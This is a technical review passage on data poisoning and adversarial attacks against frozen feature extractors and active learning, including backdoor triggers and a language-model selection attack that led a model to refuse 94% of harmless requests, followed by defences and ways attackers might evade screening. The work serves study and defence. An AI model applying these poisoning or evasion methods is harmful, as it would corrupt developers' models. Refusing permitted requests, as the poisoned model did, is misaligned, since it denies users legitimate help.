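According to the paper's introduction, the attack gets 94.8% of the poisons selected even when clean examples outnumber them 50 to 1. That figure averages all six settings, including the two on STL10, where the ratio was only about 7 to 1. The claim still holds, because the mean was 96% in the other four settings, where the ratio was above 60 to 1.

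The accuracy drop of more than 50 percentage points reported in the introduction occurred in only one of the six settings, STL10 with a one-layer head. In the other five, accuracy fell by 9 to 17 points.

STL10 is the only one of the three datasets on which the attack turned a good classifier into a bad one, because the classifiers for the other two were weak even without an attack. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on each task, and the audio heads reached only about 25%. The CIFAR-10 heads reached 43%, compared with 93% for the head that Lu and colleagues trained on the full dataset. Müller and Böttinger used far fewer labels, and they apparently gave ResNet-50 the CIFAR-10 pictures at their original width of 32 pixels, which leaves little detail for it to use.

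Müller's doctoral thesis, *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data* (2022), later repeated the STL10 tests with the same extractor and reports the new results alongside the original ones. In the new runs, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 39.4% with one layer and from 82.4% to 64.5% with two. Accuracy under attack differs from the original results by about 5 points in each case, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

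### Why the poisons keep getting selected: a derivation

Müller and Böttinger show by experiment that the attack works but do not derive why. The derivation below covers an idealised case in which a linear head with ten classes is trained with log-loss and the poisons' features are all exactly zero.

As in Wang and colleagues' test for identifying an extractor, an all-zero feature vector reduces the head's logits to the offsets b. These usually start at zero, and 20 training examples are unlikely to move them far. Each of the ten classes therefore gets a probability of about 10%, and the entropy is close to its maximum of 2.30. If one offset is 0.5 higher than the rest, its class gets 15.5% and the others get 9.4% each, but the entropy is still 2.29. An ordinary picture scores this high only if its features make all ten logits nearly equal, so the learner asks about the poisons first.

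After the annotator labels some poisons, the head must still give every poison the same probabilities, because their features are identical. The log-loss on the labelled poisons is lowest when each class's probability matches its share of the labels, which is 10% per class if the labels are balanced. The entropy then stays at its maximum, so the learner queries another poison next.

The labels arrive in a random order, so they are not perfectly balanced at first. Suppose the first 20 poisons contain 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 pictures of the ten classes. The best-fitting probabilities then have an entropy of 2.11, which is still much higher than the 0.69 of a picture that could be either of two classes. The attacker needs class balance because if nine of the first ten poisons were dogs and the tenth a cat, the entropy would fall to 0.33 and the learner would move on to other pictures.

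The labels also have no direct effect on the weights. The gradient of the log-loss with respect to W is

(p − y)zᵀ,

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, give the same formula for a network's last layer. If z is zero, so is the gradient, whatever the label. The offsets do have a gradient, p − y, but over a balanced set of labels these gradients cancel out when the prediction is uniform. The weights thus learn nothing from the 500 labels.

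A two-layer head behaves differently because its first layer has its own offsets. These can produce hidden values above zero even when z is zero, so the poisons' labels change the second layer's weights. This may be one reason the two-layer heads selected fewer poisons on the image datasets.

### Wasted labels or a damaged classifier

If real heads behave like the idealised one, the harm is mostly a wasted labelling budget. The developer pays for 500 labels and gets a classifier that has learned from only 20 examples. The results fit this explanation fairly well, since accuracy under attack rises with the number of clean examples. On STL10 it was 34.7% with 20 clean examples and 70.0% with 90, while the two audio heads, with 20 and 21, were almost equally accurate. (The heads with more clean examples also had an extra layer, so this isn't a controlled comparison.)

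Müller and Böttinger don't report the accuracy of a head trained on the 20 starting examples alone. If that head also scored about 35% on STL10, the poisons only wasted the 500 extra labels. If it scored 55%, the developer would have been better off without them.

Some evidence suggests extra damage. Gupte and colleagues reached 48% accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with an average of one randomly chosen picture per class. Separating ten classes with about two pictures of each should be easier, yet the ResNet-50 head scored only 35%. This comparison is only a hint, because Gupte and colleagues used DINOv2, a much stronger extractor than ResNet-50.

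The real heads differed from the idealised one in two ways that could cause such damage. First, the collisions were approximate. The search removed 98.0% to 99.8% of the initial loss, leaving small differences between the poisons. A head can fit the poisons' labels by putting large weights on these differences, but these weights then distort its predictions for ordinary pictures. Second, the researchers used early stopping, which ends training when the loss stops improving. If they measured that loss on data that was mostly poisons, it could hardly fall below ln 10, and training may have ended before the head had learned much from the clean pictures.

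Another useful test would be to continue querying after the poisons run out. In the idealised case, accuracy should recover, because the poisons have left the weights unchanged. An attacker could prevent this only by supplying at least as many poisons as the developer can label. In the STL10 tests, the 500 poisons were already about an eighth of the pool.

### Other selection rules and newer extractors

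Müller and Böttinger assume the attacker doesn't know the active learning algorithm, but they tested only entropy sampling. Their attack would probably also work on least confidence, since a uniform prediction has the lowest possible top probability. It might work less well on margin sampling, because any picture near the boundary between two classes also has a small margin.

Selection rules that favor varied examples should be much harder to exploit. Ash and colleagues warn that selecting by uncertainty alone can fill a batch with nearly identical examples, which is what the attacker does deliberately here. Their method, BADGE, calculates the last-layer gradient that each example would produce if the model's current prediction were correct, then picks a batch of examples whose gradients tend to be large and far apart. All poisons with zero features have the same gradient, zero, so once BADGE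 has picked one, it can't pick another in the same batch.

Gupte and colleagues add variety by clustering. They shortlist the most uncertain pictures, 50 times as many as they will label. They then group these by their features and label one picture from each group. In a ten-class task, they would label 10 pictures per round from a shortlist of 500. If the 500 highest-scoring pictures in the pool were all poisons, they would fill the shortlist, and clustering would not help in the first round. In the second round, the remaining 490 poisons would share the shortlist with 10 ordinary pictures. The poisons would form one tight group, so about nine of the ten labels would go to ordinary pictures. An attacker would need many more than 500 poisons to keep control after the first round.

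No one appears to have tested either method against this attack, but developers have other reasons to use them. For example, clustering raised entropy sampling's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 16.6 points in Gupte and colleagues' second round.

The attacker may also be unable to reach the zero vector on newer extractors. Layer normalisation usually rules it out, and so does scaling every feature vector to length 1, as *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* describes. This scaling would multiply a feature vector of length 0.01 by 100, along with any differences between the poisons. The attacker would have to choose another μ without knowing where the head is uncertain. There seems to be no published test of the attack on DINOv2, SigLIP or a comparable encoder.

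### Training the extractor as well

Müller and Böttinger report that the attack fails completely if the developer unfreezes the extractor and trains it together with the head. The extractor can then learn to separate the poisons' features, as happened with Shafahi and colleagues' single poison. The paper gives no figures for this test.

They don't consider retraining the extractor a satisfactory defence, for three reasons. It takes many labelled examples, which the developer doesn't have at the start of active learning, so the attacker can fill the training set with poisons before retraining becomes possible. It also takes much more computation than training a head, and it is likely to cause overfitting with so few examples.

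In Müller's thesis, unfreezing the extractor with a very small learning rate, about 0.000001, didn't work as a defence. With a one-layer head, the learner still selected every poison, and accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 39.4% when the extractor was frozen. With a two-layer head, accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 64.5% when frozen. Unfreezing therefore helps only if training changes the weights enough to separate the poisons.

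### Other attacks on data selection

Researchers had already attacked active learning without pretrained extractors. In the experiments in *Adversarial Learning* (2017), strict uncertainty sampling selected the attacker's examples in every round, which lowered accuracy for the first 15 queries. The attack barely affected a different selection rule. The attack was also limited because examples placed close to a nearly correct decision boundary can help the model refine it.

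More recent attacks use active learning to plant backdoors. Zhi and colleagues added a faint wave pattern to correctly labelled pictures as a trigger, then varied the pictures' noise, blur and brightness to raise their entropy. On CIFAR-10, entropy sampling selected 89.4% of these poisoned pictures, compared with 29.1% without the optimisation and about 9% under random selection. The trigger then worked on 43.7% of test pictures, up from 29.7%.

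This attack requires access to the current model's weights. When Zhi and colleagues tried the same poisons on other models, entropy sampling selected them no more often than random selection, because different models are uncertain about different pictures. Müller and Böttinger's attack avoids this problem if the attacker knows the extractor, because any linear head with nearly equal offsets is uncertain at z = 0.

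An attacker could also wait until the learner has chosen its pictures and poison only those. *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025) found that this consistently worked better than poisoning the pool beforehand, but few attackers could alter pictures that a developer has already selected.

Language models face a related risk, because developers often use an automatic selector to score and choose the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. In *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) wrote many versions of each harmful example, scored them with a copy of the selector and submitted the highest-scoring one. With one selector, this made the harmful examples 6.07 times as common in the selected data as in the pool, compared with 1.21 times without the scoring step. The model trained on the selected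 data refused 94% of harmless requests, up from 0%. The attack doesn't use feature collisions, and its success depends on both the selector and the type of harm. The same selector chose none of the insecure-code examples, while another made them 6.67 times as common in the selected data as in the pool.

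## Defences: fine-tuning, robust extractors and screening

A feature collision works only if the attacker's copy of the extractor behaves like the developer's, if a small change to a picture can move its features a long way, and if that change reaches the extractor intact. Poisoning also requires the developer to train on the altered pictures. A developer can therefore change the extractor, use one whose features are hard to move, clean each picture before the extractor processes it, or screen the training data.

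### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who learns that a developer blurs every picture can include the blur in the search for δ. In an adaptive test, researchers assume that the attacker knows about the defence and design an attack on the whole defended system. Without such a test, a low success rate may only mean that the researchers designed their attack for the undefended model.

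Some defences disable gradient search without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 50. Changing a value from 110 to 111 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search stops. But changing it from 124 to 126 moves the rounded value from 100 to 150, so an attacker who searches in another way could still find small, harmful changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in a 2018 paper, cited by Belousov and colleagues, that such "obfuscated gradients" give a false sense of security.

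Adversarial training adds no separate component that an attacker would have to bypass. An attack that uses all the weights of the finished model is therefore already adaptive, though it still has to be strong to be a good test. Many researchers use AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one that needs no gradients.

### What survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the extractor stopped some of the attacks described earlier and barely affected others. In *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of building a ResNet-18 classifier, then attacked each classifier with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures, then under attack.

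| Task | Trained from scratch | Head on frozen extractor | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6% / 40.2% | 86.5% / 3.4% | 89.8% / 15.7% |
| Flowers | 61.3% / 56.0% | 88.0% / 8.2% | 92.0% / 27.9% |
| Cars | 74.5% / 53.6% | 41.9% / 0.1% | 81.3% / 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% / 57.3% | 78.5% / 0.0% | 95.5% / 1.3% |

Fine-tuned networks resisted the attack better than frozen extractors, but worse than networks that had never seen ImageNet.

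Part of this gap came from using a weak attack. When Zhang and colleagues switched to AutoAttack with the same budget, accuracy on the flowers fell to 3.5% for the network trained from scratch and 11.4% for the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model did better here, although they write that fine-tuned models did worse by every measure. On CIFAR-10, the network trained from scratch still did better, with 18.6% accuracy against 0.4%.

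They also tested more directly whether fragile patterns survive fine-tuning, by computing universal perturbations on the original ImageNet network and adding them to pictures from the new tasks. The perturbations clearly lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but hardly affected the ones trained from scratch, so the fine-tuned networks must still have relied on some of the same fragile patterns. How much the extractor changes during fine-tuning also matters. In the active-learning study, unfreezing it with a very small learning rate gave no protection.

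### Retraining from random weights

In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) tested Rezaei and Liu's attack, which drives one feature to an extreme value, on ResNet-18 classifiers for five tasks. Depending on the task, the attack changed a correct answer to a wrong one for 86% to 96% of pictures when the extractor was frozen, and for 14% to 89% after ordinary fine-tuning. For networks trained from random weights, the figure was only 3% to 7%, but these networks were much less accurate on unaltered pictures. On photographs of human actions, for example, their accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 77.2% for fine-tuned networks.

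Renofeation is designed to combine the accuracy of pretraining with the low attack success of random weights. The developer trains a new network from random weights to label the pictures correctly. At the same time, the network learns to reproduce the pretrained network's features on those pictures, a technique called feature distillation. This passes on knowledge without making the two networks respond alike to pictures that an attacker has altered. To keep the new network from copying the old one too closely, Chin and colleagues switch off 10% of the features at random during training and average the weights from many points late in training.

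The attack succeeded on 6.9% of pictures on average, compared with 74.3% for DELTA, a fine-tuning method that also matches features but starts from the pretrained weights. The noise was necessary, because without it, the attack still succeeded on 60.8% of the action photographs when training combined random initial weights with feature distillation.

The defence loses little accuracy on most tasks. Renofeation was slightly more accurate than DELTA on birds and actions, and at most 1.6 percentage points less accurate on flowers and indoor scenes. It was 6.3 points less accurate on dogs, probably because the dog pictures come from ImageNet, so the pretrained weights already suit them. Training takes at least three times as many steps as fine-tuning, and the developer can no longer use one frozen extractor for several tasks.

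Chin and colleagues built every attack on the public network. They did not test an attacker who trains a Renofeation network on similar pictures and builds the attack on that instead. They also compared Renofeation with adversarial training, and the attack succeeded on 17% to 86% of pictures against the adversarially trained networks. This comparison does not show that Renofeation is more robust in general, because adversarial training is meant to resist attackers who have the finished model. Renofeation trains only on unaltered pictures and has no obvious protection against such attackers.

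The perturbation budget was also unusually large, at 0.4 of the pixel range (102 of 255 steps). A smaller, less visible change would presumably succeed less often against the undefended models too.

### Robust pretraining and a robust head

Adversarial pretraining is meant to produce features that change little when the input changes slightly. By the sensitivity theorems, such features protect a linear head even on a task the extractor was not trained on. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of this protection carries over to new tasks.

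In adversarial linear probing, one of their methods, the developer searches at each training step for perturbations that fool the whole classifier, but updates only the head. With an ordinary extractor, the resulting classifier was less than 5% accurate under attack on both datasets they tried. Starting from CLIP, which was trained on far more data, gave no better robustness than starting from an ordinary ImageNet extractor. These results fit the earlier CIFAR-100 experiment, in which a robustly trained head on an ordinary extractor got every attacked picture wrong.

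The results were much better with an adversarially pretrained Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer. The table gives averages over five datasets.

| Adversarial training on the new task | Clean accuracy | Gradient attack, 8/255 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 79.0% | 37.5% | 44.9% |
| Whole network, starting with a random head | 76.3% | 40.0% | 48.3% |
| Head first, then whole network | 84.0% | 46.3% | 57.0% |

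The AutoAttack figures are higher because Hua and colleagues limited perturbations to only 4/255 on three of the five datasets. Training the head first improved both kinds of accuracy, as Kumar and colleagues had found for unfamiliar data.

A robust extractor protects less well against perturbations larger than those used in its training. On dog photographs, a robust extractor with an adversarially trained head kept 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 30.9% at 8/255. Hua and colleagues attribute the drop to pretraining with perturbations of 4/255.

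These tests are adaptive because they attack the complete classifier. They measure whether the classifier gives wrong labels, not whether an attacker can match a chosen picture's features. However, Engstrom and colleagues had already found that their feature-matching search failed on robust networks unless they allowed large changes to the input.

The main drawback is the extra computation. A seven-step search adds seven forward and backward passes through the network to every training step. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes adversarial pretraining from scratch as computationally intensive and recommends fine-tuning an existing encoder instead.

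### Limiting how far features can move

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tune CLIP's image encoder with an objective that limits feature displacement directly. If f₀ is the original encoder and f the new one, the loss for a picture x is

max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

For each picture, ten gradient steps find the perturbation that moves the new encoder's features furthest from the original ones. Training then updates the encoder to bring the features back towards the originals. The method requires no labels, captions or downstream task. Since the perturbation may be zero, training also keeps the features of unaltered pictures close to their original values, so existing heads and language models continue to work.

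The objective also limits collisions. Suppose the original features of a dog picture and a truck picture lie D apart, and the square root of the loss is at most s for each. Any permitted change then moves each picture's features by at most s, so the two sets of features stay at least D − 2s apart. If D is 10 and s is 2, the attacker cannot bring them closer than 6. This separation is not guaranteed for new pictures, because training only lowers the average loss on ImageNet pictures and a ten-step search can miss the worst perturbation.

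Schlarmann and colleagues trained one encoder on perturbations of up to 2/255 and another on perturbations of up to 4/255. They then classified pictures from 13 other datasets by comparing each picture's features with those of captions.

| Image encoder | Clean accuracy | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
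| Fine-tuned at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The averages combine very different results across datasets. With the first robust encoder, clean accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 98.5% on everyday objects (STL-10), but from 62.6% to 25.4% on satellite images (EuroSAT). Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP, so the lost accuracy is likely to matter more than the added computation.

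An older method, TeCoA, adversarially trains CLIP to pick the right ImageNet caption. It did better on ImageNet but averaged only 60.0% clean accuracy on the other datasets at the 2/255 setting. TeCoA's training does not account for how the features change for captions outside ImageNet. It also compares only vector directions, so the vectors' lengths can change freely, which can disrupt a language model that uses the full vectors.

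Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the usual CLIP encoder in LLaVA, a vision-language model, with their own encoders, without retraining anything else. LLaVA's accuracy on general questions about pictures fell from 74.5% to 71.7% with the 2/255 encoder and 68.3% with the 4/255 encoder. Under attack at 4/255, its accuracy rose from 0% to 23.0% and 30.5%, respectively.

In another test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA output each of six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, for each of 25 pictures. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded at 2/255. With the encoder trained at 4/255, none succeeded even at 4/255. The researchers ran each attack for 10,000 steps, because attacks with only 500 steps were much less successful and would have made the undefended model look safer than it was.

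All these attacks ran through the defended encoder, so they count as adaptive, although the classification tests used only two of AutoAttack's components. None of the attacks tried to match another image's features, so the argument that the defence prevents collisions rests on the training objective.

Later methods have not removed the trade-off. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes adversarial fine-tuning on web pictures and their captions. A smaller CLIP encoder trained this way averaged 56.1% accuracy on clean images and 33.6% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) adds robust text encoders, but its experiments do not cover attacks that alter a picture and its text together.

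### Choosing a more robust extractor

A developer who lacks the resources for adversarial training can still choose among existing extractors. Çağatan and colleagues compared eight ResNet-50 extractors, one supervised and seven trained without labels, and their results show how much this choice helps. The table gives clean accuracy, then average accuracy under attack, for the supervised extractor and three of the others.

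| Frozen extractor | ImageNet | Other classification tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% / 40.5% | 80.5% / 40.3% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% / 36.5% | 80.3% / 37.8% |
| SwAV | 75.3% / 32.6% | 79.2% / 32.4% |
| Supervised | 76.1% / 34.5% | 74.6% / 31.2% |

Under attack, MoCo v3 was about 9 points more accurate than the supervised extractor on the other tasks, with no extra overhead. The advantage narrowed with fine-tuning. In a test of detecting people in images, the two extractors scored almost the same under attack, with 18.5 for MoCo v3 and 18.0 for the supervised extractor.

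These averages also overstate the extractors' robustness because they include universal perturbations, which add the same noise to every picture. On ImageNet, MoCo v3 kept 48% accuracy under universal perturbations but only 34% under noise tailored to each picture. None of these extractors has a defence for an attacker to bypass, so the remaining uncertainty is whether stronger attacks would lower the scores further.

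### Combining several extractors

In February 2026, Lei and colleagues proposed ZePAD, a defence meant to improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy. It combines three networks, each with its own head. The developer fine-tunes two public extractors on adversarial examples and trains the third network on unaltered pictures from their own data. An attacker who has prepared a perturbation for one public extractor must also fool the others.

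The networks' votes depend on their confidence. If a network's highest class probability is m, its vote has a weight proportional to

m·e^(3(m − 0.5)).

A network that is 90% confident gets a weight of 2.99, and one that is 60% confident gets 0.81. Lei and colleagues expect the network trained on clean data to be more confident on ordinary pictures, and the adversarially trained ones to be more confident on altered pictures.

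They tested ZePAD with extractors from 11 training methods. The main attack was AdvEncoder, the perturbation generator described earlier, with a budget of 10/255. The table gives average clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| Extractor trained on | New task | One frozen extractor | ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 93.3% / 22.4% | 93.6% / 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 82.6% / 52.0% | 82.5% / 73.1% |
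| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 66.4% / 13.1% | 94.6% / 87.0% |
| ImageNet | STL-10 | 63.7% / 36.0% | 80.6% / 71.0% |

Making a model robust may still reduce its clean accuracy, despite ZePAD's large gains. On house numbers, the undefended classifier uses frozen features learned from animals and vehicles, whereas ZePAD includes a network trained on house numbers. A fairer baseline would include that network too. For individual extractors, clean accuracy sometimes fell, by up to 3.8 points on CIFAR-10.

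ZePAD did better than earlier defences in the same tests. With one ImageNet extractor on STL-10, it reached 82.1% clean accuracy and 73.3% under attack, compared with 68.7% and 62.3% for Gen-AF, a method for adversarially fine-tuning pretrained encoders. Much of the benefit may come from using several different networks. In one test on animal photographs, combining three networks without adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4%, and adding adversarial training raised it to 74.7%.

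Running ZePAD takes about 30% longer than running a single extractor and uses more than twice the memory. The developer also has to train one network and fine-tune two others, though Lei and colleagues reuse the fine-tuned pair for new tasks.

In what Lei and colleagues call a white-box test, the attacker knows both public extractors. Accuracy under attack remained high, averaging 80.1% on CIFAR-10. But an attacker with full knowledge of the finished system would optimise against all three networks, their heads and the voting rule together, and the experiments did not include this attack.

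Collisions could be a particular problem for the voting rule. If an attacker gives a dog picture the features of a real truck in one network, that network will be as confident about the dog picture as it is about the truck, so its vote will count heavily. None of the five attacks that Lei and colleagues tried is designed to match the features of a chosen picture.

### Cleaning pictures by dithering

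A developer can also process pictures before they reach the extractor, without retraining anything. Belousov and colleagues tested Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique that reproduces an image with only a few colour levels. It rounds each pixel value to the nearest permitted level and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels it has not yet processed. If the permitted levels are 0, 0.5 and 1, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.5, and the remaining 0.1 is spread over those neighbours. Local average brightness changes little, but the precise pattern of small differences that makes up δ mostly disappears. An optional blur then smooths out the dots.

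The main tests used a small DINOv2 extractor and a perturbation budget of 3/255. The strongest attack, SIA, averages gradients over copies of the image that have been randomly resized, rotated or otherwise altered, so that the noise still works after the image is processed. In the informed version, the attacker also simulates the reduction to a few levels. The table gives classification accuracy.

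| Processing | Clean | SIA | Informed SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.4% | – |
| Blur only | 90.8% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.7% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 90.8% | 79.6% | 77.3% |

A diffusion model that removed strong noise kept 79.4% accuracy under SIA but lowered clean accuracy to 80.6%. Dithering with blur lowered clean accuracy by only 4 points in classification and by about 7 in both image segmentation and retrieval. Larger extractors may lose less clean performance. On a 300-million-parameter DINOv2, dithering without blur lowered the clean retrieval score only from 88.9 to 88.6, and the score under SIA was 88.9.

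Belousov and colleagues were right to test an informed attacker, but the attack they used seems weak. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they applied it when running the network forwards and ignored it when computing the gradient, which is a standard workaround. When the attacker did this at every step, accuracy on the undefended model rose from 0.4% to 91.6%, so the attack had nearly stopped working. Rounding at only half of the steps worked better. Even then, an attacker who used the defender's own three levels did worse than one who ignored the defence, leaving 81.0% accuracy instead of 79.6%. An attacker with more knowledge should be able to do at least as well. The simulation also appears to have left out the blur, which has a simple gradient and would be easy to include. The drop of about 2 points is therefore probably an underestimate.

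On PaliGemma, dithering with three levels raised accuracy on yes/no questions under SIA from 71.0% to 88.3%, but lowered clean accuracy from 95.9% to 92.3%. Clean accuracy fell more on questions with numeric answers, from 72.7% to 62.9%. The informed attack covered only the DINOv2 tasks.

Dithering might disrupt collisions more easily than it disrupts displacement attacks, because a collision has to match many features at once, while a displacement can end almost anywhere. Belousov and colleagues did not test this.

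### Screening training data and submitted pictures

A developer who stores feature vectors can screen them with little computation. They can search for pairs of pictures with nearly identical features but different labels or very different pixels. A dataset of 10,000 pictures has about 50 million pairs, a manageable number of distances to compute. They can also search for features outside the range that trusted pictures produce.

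The table gives the results one would expect from the way each attack works. It does not report experiments.

| Attack | Would coinciding features reveal it? | Would unusual features reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| One poison that imitates a test picture | Only if similar pictures with the right label are in the data | No |
| Several poisons surrounding a test picture | Probably not | Usually not |
| Active-learning poisons mapped to the zero vector | Yes | Yes |
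| Many submitted pictures mapped to one real picture | Yes, if the developer compares submissions | No |
| One feature driven to 1,000 | Only if several such pictures use the same feature | Yes |
| Features pushed away from their original position | Only if many altered pictures end up together | Sometimes |

The first row depends on the target. A dog picture with the features of an ordinary fish would have fish as its nearest neighbours, so its "dog" label would stand out. If the target is an unusual fish that is not in the training set, there may be no close neighbours to compare the picture with. Poisons that surround a target are even harder to find, because none of them has to be near it.

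Checking for unusual features cannot catch an altered picture whose features closely resemble those of a real one. Sabour and colleagues' altered pictures passed similar tests for this reason. The check works well against attacks that rely on extreme feature values. Rezaei and Liu's attack almost never worked with feature values close to those of ordinary faces, so an attacker who stayed within the normal range to pass the check would probably fail. A related check that removes outliers by their pixel values undid most of the damage from indiscriminate poisoning.

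An informed attacker can often evade a check that uses a fixed threshold to flag near-identical features. Suppose the developer flags pairs whose features lie within 1 unit of each other. In the earlier near-collision example, "truck" led by 5 and the weights of the two classes differed by 2, so any dog picture whose features were within 2.5 units of the truck's would be labelled "truck". The attacker could aim for a distance of 1.5, which would produce that label without triggering the check.

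Computing features with a second extractor should make an attack harder. Collisions mostly fail to carry over between ordinary networks, so two very different pictures are worth inspecting if their features match in one network but not in the other. To pass this check, an attacker would have to match both sets of features. If the two sets are independent and equally large, the square-root formula implies that the change to the picture must be about 1.4 times as large as for one set.

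Lei and colleagues tested a screening rule that flagged a picture as adversarial if ZePAD's adversarially trained networks were more confident than its clean network by at least 0.1. The rule was right 82.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 63.9% on house numbers. These tests used AdvEncoder, not an attacker who knew the rule. Even with 82.5% accuracy, the rule would be hard to use where attacks are rare. If it were that accurate on both adversarial and harmless pictures, and 100 pictures in 100,000 were attacks, it would catch about 83 of them and wrongly flag about 17,500 harmless ones.
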